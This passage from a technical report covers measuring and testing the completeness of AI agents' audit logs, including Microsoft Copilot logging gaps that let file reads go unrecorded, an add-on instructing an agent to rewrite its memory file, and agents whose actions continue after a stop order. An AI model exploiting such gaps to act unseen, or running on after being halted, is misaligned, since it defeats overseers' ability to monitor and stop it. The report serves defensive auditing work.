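The shop can take its list of actions from the agent's tool manifest, which names the tools the agent may call. It can compile the possible outcomes from the errors each tool can raise and the policy rules that can block an action. It can take the list of halts from the stop reasons in the harness's code.

The shop's agent has six types of action. With the five outcomes that Sharif defines, that makes 30 cells:

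| Action | Success | Failure | Timeout | Denied | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | Record returned | Database error | No answer | No access rights | Impossible |
| Issue a refund | Paid | Order not found | No answer | €240 without approval | Payment service holds it for a person to check |
| Send an email | Sent | Mail server rejects it | No answer | Not the customer's address | Impossible |
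| Write a file | Saved | Disk full | Impossible | No access rights | Impossible |
| Delegate | Task done | Other agent reports an error | No answer | Agent not on the shop's list | Impossible |
| Request approval | Staff reply | Message not delivered | No reply | Impossible | Impossible |

The six halts (turn cap, spending cap, time limit, policy block, human stop and crash) each add one cell, bringing the total to 36. Seven cells are impossible in this shop, which leaves 29 to measure.

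Each cell marked impossible needs a reason and the version of the rules that reason depends on. For example, file writes can't time out because the harness sets no time limit for them, but the next release could change that. A cell shouldn't be marked impossible just because it has never had an entry, since the log may be failing to record that outcome. If an entry turns up in a cell marked impossible, the inventory is wrong and someone should correct it.

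Some events need a counting rule. A request for approval that staff reject still counts as a success, because the agent got its answer. A blocked €240 refund belongs in both the "denied" cell and the policy-block cell, but the shop should count it only once in any total. A cancelled call with an unknown outcome fits none of the five columns, so the shop can count it as a timeout or add a sixth column.

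### Actions the manifest omits

Zhao points out that only the record of a run shows what an agent did, since the configuration shows just what it could do. The configuration can also be too coarse. A tool that runs shell commands takes up one line in the manifest, but it needs several rows because the agent can use it to delete files, download programs or send email.

The harness also does things that no tool call requests. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording when the harness changes what the model has to work with, such as by compaction (shortening the conversation so that it fits), consolidating the agent's long-term memory, or rolling back to an earlier state. If the shop's harness shortened a long conversation and lost the customer's request not to be emailed, a later email would look like disobedience unless the log showed the shortening. The evidence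 for the proposal comes from controlled runs with deliberate faults. Checking whether an instruction survived also requires a call to a model, and no one has yet measured how often that check would catch real failures.

An action can also be listed under a misleading name. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and found an add-on with instructions for the agent to modify MEMORY.md, a file that influences the agent's behaviour in later sessions. In the shop's matrix, this would count as another successful file write, so writes to the agent's memory need their own row.

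People also raise the agent's refund limit, publish new versions of it or turn off part of its logging, and none of these changes appear in the manifest.

The shop can look for missing rows by searching its code for every place that opens a network connection, writes to disk or starts another program, and matching each one to a row. It can also add a row called "other", where the harness puts any action it can't classify. Sharif's format has a similar signal, a refusal code for requested actions outside the agent's registered set, though some of those requests will be for tools the model made up. Neither the code search nor the "other" row finds actions that bypass the harness. Finding those requires a record from outside the harness.

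### Four metrics

Nian and colleagues define two metrics for actions and two for the phases of a run. The action metrics, Action Coverage Rate (ACR) and Record Fidelity (RF), are the coverage and fidelity used throughout this report. Lifecycle Phase Coverage (LPC) is the share of phases that are visible in the log, and Gap Burden (GB) is the total length of the phases that aren't.

| Symbol | Meaning |
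|---|---|
| S_rel | The steps of the run that matter for the audit |
| F̂(s) | The fields about step s that the log preserves, across all its entries |
| S_cov | The steps in S_rel for which the log preserves at least one field |
| F_obs(s) | The smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct the effect of step s |
| I | A segment: an unbroken series of steps in the same phase |
| q | The number of segments in the run |

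Bars around a set mean the number of items in it, and bars around a segment mean its length. The symbol ∩ means the items two sets have in common, and Σ means a sum.

```
ACR = |S_cov| / |S_rel|

RF  = (1 / |S_cov|) × Σ ( |F_obs(s) ∩ F̂(s)| / |F_obs(s)| )
      summed over every step s in S_cov

LPC = (number of observed segments) / q

GB  = Σ |I|
      summed over every segment I that is not observed
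```

A segment counts as observed if a reader of the log can infer that it happened and which phase it was. The organisation can measure segment length in steps or in time, as long as it always uses the same unit.

In this constructed run, a customer wants €240 back for a coffee machine, and each step needs four fields (action, arguments, result and time):

| Step | What happened | Phase | Duration | Fields in the log |
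|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer's record | Lookup | 1 s | 4 |
| 2 | Requested the refund; the harness blocked it | Refusal | 1 s | 0 |
| 3 | Asked staff for approval; they agreed | Approval | 300 s | 4 |
| 4 | Refunded €240 | Payment | 2 s | 4 |
| 5 | Emailed the customer; no answer from the mail server | Notification | 30 s | 2 |
| 6 | Emailed again; no answer | Retry | 30 s | 0 |
| 7 | Emailed again; no answer | Retry | 30 s | 0 |
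| 8 | Wrote a file asking staff to phone her because email had failed | Fallback | 1 s | 4 |

The log contains some information about five of the eight steps, so ACR is 5/8, or 62.5%. RF is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 5, or 90%. Steps 6 and 7 form a single segment, so the run has seven segments. The log shows all of them except the refusal and the retry, so LPC is 5/7, or about 71%. GB is 1 + 60 = 61 seconds.

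LPC can be low even when ACR is high. If the log also recorded steps 6 and 7, but only with the word "email", ACR would rise to 7/8. LPC would stay at 5/7 because a reader couldn't tell whether these steps were retries or two further messages.

GB distinguishes short gaps from long ones. If the log had omitted the approval instead of the refusal, LPC would still be 5/7, but GB would be 360 seconds. However, the length of a gap is a poor indicator of how important the missing step is. The refusal lasted one second, so omitting it barely affects GB, but it is the step that shows the agent first tried to pay without approval.

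Because F̂(s) combines all the entries about a step, an intent record with the arguments and an outcome record with the result can together reach full fidelity. But ACR counts a step as covered if the log preserves even one field, so a harness that reliably writes intent records will score 100% on failed refunds even if it never records that they failed. For a cell such as "refund, timeout", the shop should count an action as logged only if its records also show the timeout.

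A run with no relevant actions gets an ACR and RF of 100% by convention. This is harmless for a whole run, but applied to single cells it would give a perfect score to every outcome that never occurred. The shop's report should print "no events" in those cells. An empty cell for a halt is ambiguous in any case, as the spending cap example showed.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable only if it meets a threshold on each of several metrics, including these four (a maximum for GB, a minimum for the others). They don't suggest thresholds, so each organisation has to choose its own.

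### What an average hides

Suppose the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions in a month. The log records all 9,900 that succeed but only 40 of the 100 that fail. Overall coverage is 99.4% (9,940 out of 10,000), while coverage of failures is 40%.

Failures are so rare that omitting them from the log barely changes overall coverage. If the log had none of the 100 failures, overall coverage would still be 99.0%. A company with a 99% target would meet it with a log that contained only successes.

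The missing entries also distort anything the shop calculates from its log. The log shows 40 failures in 9,940 actions, a failure rate of 0.4%, but the true rate is 1%. A manager using the log to decide whether the agent is reliable enough to issue larger refunds would see fewer than half of the agent's failures.

Even the 40% is an average. The failures might divide like this:

| Cell | Happened | Logged | Coverage |
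|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, success | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100% |
| Email, failure | 38 | 38 | 100% |
| File, failure | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Refund, timeout | 55 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,940 | 99.4% |

The shop has no record of any refund that timed out, and those refunds are the most likely to be paid twice. A cell at 0% suggests that the path has no working log call. If some entries are present, as in the cell at 29%, that suggests the call works only under some conditions or entries are lost later.

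The shop should therefore report each cell separately, with both the count and the percentage, because "3 of 3" is much weaker evidence than "300 of 300". It should also report the lowest-scoring cell and how many possible cells had no events. If it needs a single target, it can require a minimum for every cell, with a higher minimum for cells that involve money.

In a test, the shop can fill in the "happened" column because it knows what it caused. In production, it needs another party's record.

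### What a check of the code can find

Software teams often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. High coverage doesn't prove that error logging works, because the error branch may run without leaving a record, or the record may lack the fields an auditor needs. For example, the refund tool catches a payment error and returns a polite sentence. A test that triggers the error runs every line of the function, so code coverage is 100%, but the log has no record of the failed refund.

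Code coverage also measures only code that exists. If a developer never wrote a handler for a cancelled refund, the coverage report will not show that it is missing.

| Measure | Question for a refund that times out |
|---|---|
| Code coverage | Did the code that handles the timeout run? |
| Log coverage | Did the timeout leave an entry in storage? |
| Fidelity | Does the entry have the order, amount, request number and time? |

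Static analysis, which examines source code and settings without running the program, can find some gaps before the agent handles any complaints. Nian and colleagues describe a scan that could flag an email tool with no structured logging where the agent calls it, or a customer-record query with no place to attach an approval. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on language models and logs, lists three common places for log statements: milestones in the program's execution, calls to outside components, and exception handlers. The shop's scan can list any of these that have no log call. It can also compare the fields in each log call with those the scan's rules require, and flag errors logged at a severity level that the production settings switch off.

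Such a scan will probably raise many false alarms, since a function that doesn't log an error may pass it to one that does. Nian and colleagues' security scan of OpenClaw gives an idea of how many, although it wasn't looking for missing log calls. It produced 680 findings, and automated sorting marked 615 (90.4%) as likely false positives. The researchers had confirmed 31 of the remaining 65, and the other 34 still needed manual review.

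Language models can help review logging code, but a person should check their findings. *Defects4Log* (2025) collected 164 real defects in logging code, such as messages that contradict the surrounding code. The models it tested often gave explanations that didn't match their verdicts.

Static analysis can't show that a particular run's log is complete. The queue may drop an entry even when the log call is present and correct, or the agent may load a new tool after the scan. Nian and colleagues list predicting such gaps from code as an open problem.

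### Gaps in Microsoft's Copilot logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's documents and email. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit record of each interaction has an AccessedResources field that lists every file, email or other resource Copilot accessed to produce its answer. The field can also show whether each access succeeded and whether a policy blocked it.

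In July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the training company Pistachio, found that Copilot's log didn't always meet this description. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he explains that when he asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally showed the access. When he also asked it not to link to the file, Copilot still gave him the summary, but the log no longer showed which file it had read. An employee could have used this to copy documents unnoticed. Korman found the incomplete entries by chance while generating log entries to test a product, so he believes that ordinary users had caused the same gap by accident.

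Korman describes the log as empty. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) more specifically describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. On that account, coverage depends on what the auditor counts. A company that counted one entry for every question to Copilot would have found complete coverage and missed the loss of fidelity. Counting file accesses instead would have shown zero coverage of these requests.

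Korman gives no technical cause. Copilot may have built its list of files from the links in its answer instead of from the files it accessed.

Microsoft's response is known mainly from Korman's account. He reported the problem on 4 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It declined to assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, because customers didn't have to install anything. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers, so they had no notice that their older logs might be incomplete. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had already drawn attention to the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

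After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros asked Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and the audit record listed the files. This test confirms the fix for one wording of the request.

The shop's matrix would not have exposed this fault. It has no row or column for the wording of a request, so both of Korman's requests fall in the same cell, the one for successful file reads. To catch faults like this, tests have to vary the request within each cell, for example by asking for the answer with and without a link, in another language, or as part of a longer task.

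Another Microsoft product failed to log some of the changes that people make to an agent, a part of the inventory that is easy to forget. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test of Copilot Studio, the service in which companies build their own Copilot agents. The researchers used Microsoft's list of logged administrative actions as their inventory. They created an agent, changed its authentication and logging settings, shared it and published it. After waiting 24 hours for slow entries to arrive, they compared the log with what they had done and found that four types of event were missing. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, turned off the recording of its conversations and published it without creating an audit entry.

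Datadog Security Labs reported the gaps in September 2025, and a retest in October found all four event types in the log. A fifth reported event was still missing, but Microsoft replied that the logging was working as intended and corrected the inventory in the documentation instead of changing the log.

By 13 November, two of the four repaired events were missing again. In March 2026 they still appeared only some of the time, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. A coverage figure therefore needs a date and a software version. The shop should repeat the measurement whenever it or one of its suppliers releases an update. It should also perform each action several times, because a single successful entry can hide an intermittent fault like this one.

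## Forcing errors and halts in tests

Of the 29 possible cells in the shop's matrix, 23 are errors, refusals, escalations or halts, and some of these may not occur for months. Instead of waiting, the shop can cause them in tests to see how the system responds, which engineers call fault injection. In a halt drill, the tester creates a halt condition, then checks that the agent stopped and that the log shows why.

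Ordinary tests can miss most of the exits in the code that runs an agent's loop, which are the points where it returns, raises an error, or leaves or restarts a step. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports 62 such exits in Crewroom, Joshi's own harness. A set of 65 general test scenarios reached 16 of them, while 150 scripted faults reached 61. These figures come from one developer's harness, and reaching an exit doesn't prove that the code there writes a correct record.

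### The procedure

1. Choose a cell from the inventory, such as "refund, timeout".
2. Write down the records that the run should produce.
3. Cause the fault. The injector, the program that causes it, keeps its own list of every fault it delivered.
4. Collect the log from permanent storage, after allowing time for slow exports.
5. Compare the log with the expected records and the injector's list.
6. Repeat with different details, then move to the next cell.

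To test the "refund, timeout" case, the tester could replace the payment service with a stand-in that accepts a €40 refund request and never answers. The log should then contain an intent record with the amount, order and request number; an outcome record marked "timeout" that refers to the intent record; and the exact error text that the model received. It should not contain a record of a successful refund.

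The tester has to write down the expected log entry before the run. Someone who reads the log first may accept an entry that says "refund failed", which is wrong because the payment service might have paid the refund. Khan (2026) similarly defined what counted as a violation before running each test in *Stop Means Stop*, a study of the stop controls in six agent frameworks.

The injector needs its own list of the faults it injects because faults often don't happen as planned. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planned 2,100 runs with a faulty tool, but in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. One of their faults, which cuts a tool's output short, fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the output was only one row long. Suppose the shop plans 20 refund timeouts, the injector's list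 shows 18, and the log contains 12. Coverage is then 12 out of 18, and the tester has six missing records to investigate instead of eight.

Without such a list, results can be unusable. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested how a harness recovers when a tool call is interrupted. In 500 trials on each of two operating systems, the injector was supposed to lose or delay a tool's response but left no receipt showing that it had. Xu classified all of these trials as unknown and ran a second experiment with receipts.

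A tester can trigger faults more reliably by scripting the model's replies so that the agent always requests the refund. Xu saved 96 replies from real models and replayed them in every version of the test. But the gaps in SWE-agent's records depended heavily on the model, and a script reproduces only the behavior that the tester thought to include, so some runs should use the shop's production model.

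### Where to inject the fault

| Layer | Faults to inject | Gaps they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model reply | Several tool calls at once; invalid arguments; a refusal; a reply that breaks off | Rejected replies that the harness doesn't save; refusals or partial replies recorded as normal answers |
| Harness | An exception between two steps; a cancelled parallel call; a crash | Intents without outcomes; records lost from memory |
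| Tool | An error; partial data; a false report of success | Swallowed exceptions; failures recorded as successes |
| Network | A connection that drops before or after the request arrives; a late reply; repeated overload | Hidden retries; unknown outcomes recorded as failures |
| Storage | A full disk; an unreachable log server; a power failure | Records lost during an outage; an agent that continues without a log |
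| Logger | A full queue; a stopped logging process; several writers at once | Dropped or damaged records; a missing alert |

Joshi's tests found faults of this kind at the model layer. When a reply broke off without the usual end marker, Crewroom stored it as complete. When the model's provider signaled a refusal, Crewroom reported an empty reply and retried the request.

If several agents share a logger, it may fail even when the test injects no fault. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an audit log silently lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. A team that tests one agent at a time would miss these losses, so it should repeat some tests with as many agents as it runs at busy times.

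To test retry code, the injector should fail the first request and accept the second, then fail every request until the harness gives up. In Joshi's tests with constant overload, the harness sent 18 requests in six bursts of three but logged "after 3 attempts". A test with a single failure wouldn't have exposed the wrong count.

Engineers injected faults into ordinary software long before agents existed. Xu cites earlier tools, FATE and DESTINI, that tested how cloud systems recover from failures. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) lists Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that practise chaos engineering, in which engineers inject faults into a distributed system and watch how it responds. The need to prove that a fault occurred isn't new either. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which injects faults into the cloud platform OpenStack, requires realistic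 tests to check that each fault activated.

### Halt drills

The simplest test is to lower a cap until an ordinary job exceeds it. For the turn cap, the tester can set the limit to two and give the agent a complaint that needs five turns. For the spending cap, the tester can set the limit to €0.50 and use a scripted model that costs €0.20 per reply, so the third reply brings the total to €0.60. The log should show the threshold, the observed €0.60 and no further model calls. The tester should then repeat the job with a €5 cap and check that no halt record appears, because a harness that wrote one at the end of every run would pass the first test.

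Lowering a cap tests the code but not the live settings. If the production file misspells the name of the spending cap, the drill can pass while the live agent has no cap. The shop can catch this by checking that the live log's regular cost readings include the threshold. At least one drill of the time limit should use a real clock. Tests with simulated clocks are faster, but Joshi found that one had hidden a real wait.

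#### Stopping during an action

To test a stop during a refund, the tester sets the stand-in payment service to hold its response. Once the service has received the request, the tester orders the agent to stop, waits, and then releases the response. This is more reliable than pausing for a fixed number of seconds and hoping the refund is still in progress. The halt record should list the refund as in progress and its outcome as unknown until someone determines it.

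The tester also has to keep watching the agent after the log records that it has stopped. Joshi interrupted Crewroom four seconds into a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to completion in all three runs. A test that only checked for a halt record would have passed. Khan found similar behaviour in many of the frameworks, where actions could take effect after the caller had received notice of a cancellation or timeout.

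The result can depend on how a developer wrote the tool. According to *Airlock* (2026), version 0.24.0 of OpenAI's Agents SDK cancels asynchronous tools the next time they pause to wait for something, but doesn't stop synchronous ones. So the shop needs a drill for each kind of tool it uses.

The timing of the stop also matters. Joshi's test plan includes stops before a request to the model, during its reply, while an approval is pending, during a tool call and while the harness waits to retry. It repeats some of these tests thirty times because nearly simultaneous events may occur in either order. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause.

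#### Killing the process

If the tester kills the harness at random moments, most kills will probably land while it is waiting for the model. The tester should choose the points around the refund instead:

| Kill point | Log after the restart | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness saves the intent record | Restart error; nothing about the refund | No request |
| After the intent record, before the request | Intent; restart error; follow-up "no request found" | No request |
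| After the request, before the reply | Intent; restart error; follow-up "paid" | Paid |
| After the reply, before the outcome record | Intent; restart error; follow-up "paid" | Paid |

The last three cases look the same in the log until someone checks the payment service's records. Xu tested a harness that crashed after an action took effect but before recording its completion. The full version checked with the target system after restarting and left no outcomes unknown, while a version without that check left the outcome unknown in all 100 trials.

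The shop should test SIGTERM and SIGKILL separately, since the harness can catch only the first. Neither test shows whether records would survive a power failure, because a harness such as Crewroom doesn't force each record onto the disk. The shop can test this by abruptly switching off a virtual machine whose storage doesn't preserve unsaved data.

#### Stopping a parent with children running

For this drill, the shop's agent delegates two jobs to sub-agents. The tester stops the parent while one sub-agent is in the middle of a tool call and the other is waiting for approval. The log should show when each sub-agent received the order to stop, who gave it and when the sub-agent actually stopped. The tester can check the stop time against the operating system's list of running processes. In 15 of 88 Crewroom runs, processes started by tools were still running one second after the harness exited.

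If the sub-agents run on another company's servers, the parent may receive only an acknowledgement when it tries to stop them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains that cancellation is a request in two common protocols for remote agent work, MCP Tasks and A2A. An acknowledgement doesn't show that the work has stopped, or that any further agents it started have stopped. The expected records should therefore list the request, the acknowledgement and the confirmed stop separately.

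The audit trail should also keep a record of halted sub-agents. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a cancelled subtask stays in the task graph by default, marked "[CANCELLED]", but the coordinating agent may remove it. The drill should cover both cases and confirm that the audit trail still shows the cancellation after the agent removes the subtask from the graph.

Finally, one sub-agent should schedule an email to be sent ten minutes later, and the tester should then stop the sub-agent's parent. A process list taken right after the stop won't show the pending email. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends an independent verifier that also checks for pending tasks and remaining access rights.

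### Fault-injection studies of agents

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, a doctoral research plan from May 2025, called chaos engineering for multi-agent systems "largely unexplored". Researchers have since injected many kinds of faults into agents, but they have mostly examined how well the agents handled them.

Kaynar and colleagues gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of tool fault. Depending on the model, the agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of faulted runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%. Partial data caused the most false answers (38%). The researchers graded final answers and didn't test whether the agents' logs were complete. Their result still matters for the shop's tests, because a tool that returns only half of a customer's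 orders can also return a success status. The log will record that status, so the tester can find the fault only if the log also preserves the data the tool returned.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) measured task completion across 1,350 combinations of agent software, model size, fault condition, task and random seed. Under faults, the larger of its two models did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one did. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered tool responses in twelve ways, and five agent configurations passed between 77 and 105 of 120 tests. It records each run at the point where it injects the fault, so a tester can compare that record with the harness's log, but it scores only the agents' behaviour.

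*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flipped two bits in a model's weights and kept the harness and tools free of faults. It measured task results and security, not logs, in 6,814 runs, including some without a fault for comparison. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) sent a halt message to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after their first or second command. It checked whether they stopped and whether their final message mentioned the halt, but the model's statement cannot replace a halt record from the harness.

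*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined the order of events in 1,191 faulted runs to see whether agents had relied on false information despite evidence against it. In 44 runs, an agent relied on a false result and evidence against it also appeared, but in 27 of these the evidence arrived only after the agent had first used the result. The researchers used the records to interpret the agents' mistakes and didn't measure how many events the records omitted. One of their faults cancels a change to an airline booking while the tool reports success, so even a log that accurately recorded the tool's reply would be wrong about the booking.

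Two other projects test whether records are good enough to diagnose faults. AgentChaosBench, from *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), injects faults into models, tools, safety checks and messages between agents, then tests whether someone can locate the fault from the trace alone. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) removes groups of fields to measure how much each group helps in finding a fault's origin. Both could help the shop choose which fields to record, but neither measures what share of forced events a harness records.

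Xu's study comes closest to the shop's test because it compares the harness's action records with a separate record kept by the target system. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, some with faults from ten classes. When Xu removed the functions that reserve and complete an action in the harness's ledger, all 170 actions in one comparison took effect without a final record. The full version had no such gaps, but it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when Xu made evidence writes fail, because it didn't mark an action as complete without evidence. Xu wrote both the harness and the target, so these figures don't show how often other harnesses lose records.

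### Deleting a log call to test the tests

A test that forces a timeout can pass because it doesn't check the log properly. The shop can find such tests through mutation testing, in which a program makes a small change to the code and runs the tests again. The change is "killed" if any test fails and "survives" if they all pass.

For example, the program deletes this line from the refund tool:

```
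log_outcome(number, "timeout")
```

A test that only checks whether the timeout error reaches the harness will still pass, so it misses the deleted log call. The tester then adds a check for the outcome record and runs the test again. The program restores the line and does the same with every other log call. It can also replace "timeout" with "success" or leave out the request number, to see whether the tests check a record's content as well as its presence.

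Standard mutation testing tools may skip logging calls. Google's approach, described in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021), doesn't mutate log statements because developers rarely test them and changes there seldom lead to useful tests. That makes sense for debugging messages, but audit records are part of the program's required output, so the shop has to include its audit calls explicitly. The Python tool in *Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python* (2026) has a suitable operation that removes a method call.

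A cruder approach, from *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016), empties a whole function. Emptying `log_outcome` would quickly show whether any test checks outcome records. But a single test that checks the records of successful refunds would fail and catch the change, even if no test checked the records of timeouts. Evidence from ordinary software supports deleting single statements instead. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites a study of 27 Java projects that found 722 statements whose deletion made no test fail. 48% of them were in functions that the cruder method wouldn't have flagged.

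Some surviving deletions are harmless because another component writes an equivalent record. Mutation testing also can't detect that a log call was never written, since there is nothing to delete, so the tests have to find those omissions by forcing errors.

The program that compares logs with expected records needs a similar test. The shop can delete an entry from a saved log and check whether the program reports the entry missing. *EnvOS* (2026) tested checkers on damaged records of agents using computers, and several failed to detect that a middle step had been removed.

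### What a clean result proves

Suppose the shop forces 60 refund timeouts and all 60 leave the expected records. The true miss rate, p, could still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no missing record in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996. For 60 runs, 3/n is 5%, and the exact value is 4.9%. A bound of 1% requires about 300 runs with no missing records. If one of the 60 records is missing, the upper bound rises to about 7.7%, but the shop should look for the cause before calculating anything.

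The bound applies only to the cell the shop tested. If the shop spread 69 runs evenly over its 23 cells for errors and halts, and all were clean, the combined upper bound would be 3/69, or about 4%. But each cell would have only three runs, which leaves an upper bound of 63% for that cell. A harness that never recorded refund timeouts would fail, but one that missed a third of them would have a 30% chance of passing the refund timeout cell.

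Sixty runs for each of the 23 cells would take 1,380 runs. Even then, a separate bound at 95% confidence for each cell wouldn't give 95% confidence that all 23 bounds hold. To get that from the same runs, the shop would have to accept a bound of just under 10% for each cell.

Independence is hard to achieve. If a script sends the same €40 refund through the same code 60 times, with the same timing, the runs may amount to a single test. Xu makes a similar point about the study's own results, where 100 pairs of trials in one comparison came from only 13 distinct model proposals. The tester should vary the amount, the timing, the wording of the complaint and the other calls in the run.

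The bound also covers only the faults that the shop injected. A real refund timeout could mean that the request never arrived, the payment service was slow, or its reply broke off halfway. If the injector only withholds replies, even 10,000 clean runs don't test what happens when a reply breaks off. *EnvOS* reports a similar limit for its improved checkers, which caught every error in one test. Its developers built the test cases after they knew the types of fault, so they don't present the result as "an unbiased coverage estimate".

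### Combined faults and realistic conditions

Faults often share a cause. If the shop's network fails, the refund can time out just as the log server becomes unreachable. Tests that inject one fault at a time could pass for both faults even if the harness loses the timeout record when they coincide. The 23 cells form 253 pairs, too many to test thoroughly by hand. The shop can start with pairs that one event could cause, such as the refund timeout and the unreachable log server, and with faults during a halt, such as a crash while the harness is stopping a sub-agent.

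Simulated tools can also behave differently from real ones. A stand-in payment service may return an error where the real one hangs, or may reject a repeated request that the real one would pay again. Kaynar and colleagues reduced this problem by using real file permissions and a real database. The shop should run a few faults against the payment company's own test service and compare the errors with those from its stand-in. The injector can also distort results. In Joshi's tests, the program between the harness and the model stopped waiting for an unresponsive provider after about 360 seconds, so Joshi had to bypass it to see how long the harness would wait.

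Drills on the live system avoid these differences but can cause real harm. A forced timeout might lead the agent to pay a customer twice, and filling the disk could stop every other program on the machine. *Safe AI Evaluation* warns that stopping an agent may trigger further activity. Changes to shared memory or settings can also affect other agents after the run ends. The shop should run the dangerous drills on a separate copy of the system and limit live ones to a test customer and actions that staff can undo.

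Live drills also leave records that look like real incidents. The shop can give auditors the injector's list so they can tell which records came from drills. Labeling the agent's request "drill" is riskier because the label might send the request through different code. After each drill, staff should restore the settings and run a normal job to confirm that its readings show the usual thresholds. Otherwise, a spending cap lowered to €0.01 for a drill would halt the agent on the next real complaint.

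## Comparing the log with a record the agent does not write

When the shop forces an error in a test, the injector's list shows which records should exist. On an ordinary night there is no such list, and the log can't supply one because it contains only what the harness wrote. The shop needs a record of the same events written by a party that the agent and its harness don't control, such as the payment service's ledger.

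### Why an intact log can be incomplete

A hash chain still verifies if the harness never logged a refund, so an intact log can still be incomplete. Zhao cites ISA 315, an international auditing standard, which makes a similar distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (every event has a record). To test completeness, financial auditors start from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and trace it into the company's books.

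Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a digest of each batch of log entries on a public blockchain, so that a company can't show one history to a customer and another to a regulator. In their tests, this exposed forked histories at all ten points they tried, while a hash chain alone exposed none. They also suggest making it harder for an action to bypass the recorder by running the gateway on hardware that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. An auditor could then check that the gateway was the published version, though an action might still bypass it.

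### Two histories that leave the same log

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao turns this gap into a proof. The argument starts with the claim that an auditor has to check. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the claim must specify four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes them, and that the auditor can obtain them
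- the rule for reaching a verdict

The shop could claim that every refund its agent issued in September met version 14 of the refund rules, and name the agent log, the staff approval system and the payment ledger as the records. "Our agent follows the refund rules" does not specify a period, a version of the rules or the records.

The verdict is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records cover every refund in the period and that each refund complied. It is "contradicted" if the records show at least one violation. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

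Zhao's model makes these assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them.
- It may omit an action, but it never records an action that it didn't take.
- An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't change or forge those records.
- An approval that an independent writer records under someone's account came from that person.

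A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Now take two possible Septembers:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds issued | €40; €240 with approval | €40; €240 with approval; €300 without approval |
| Agent log | €40; €240 with approval | €40; €240 with approval |
| The shop's claim | True | False |

An auditor who reads only the agent log has the same evidence in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable" in both. Zhao derives three corollaries:

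- **Coverage:** if a violating action could always have happened without changing the independent records that the auditor reads, no sound rule can ever return "supported".
- **Authorization:** the same is true if the policy requires a person to approve each action with its arguments, and the independent records don't show that approval for every action.
- **Signed logs:** signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the audited party's own entries don't help, because an omitted refund changes none of them.

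Contradicting a claim is easier. If the payment ledger shows that the agent issued the €300 refund, and a complete approval log contains no approval for it, the claim is false even if other records are missing.

The impossibility result depends mainly on the audited party being able to omit an action from everything the auditor reads. Without the assumptions that the harness invents no entries and the payment service makes no mistakes, even more histories would fit the same evidence. The result would not hold if every refund had to pass through a gateway run by someone else, because history 2 would then leave a different record.

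The honesty assumptions do matter for contradiction. If the payment ledger could contain false entries, the €300 refund might never have happened. In Zhao's constructed email case, the agent's own entry helps show that the agent sent the offending message, so the verdict would be weaker if a harness could invent entries.

Soundness is also a strict standard, since it allows no wrong verdict in any possible history. An auditor who accepts some risk of error can still estimate how much is missing. Zhao has not tested the method on real audits, and presents the conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

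### How well readers notice a false record

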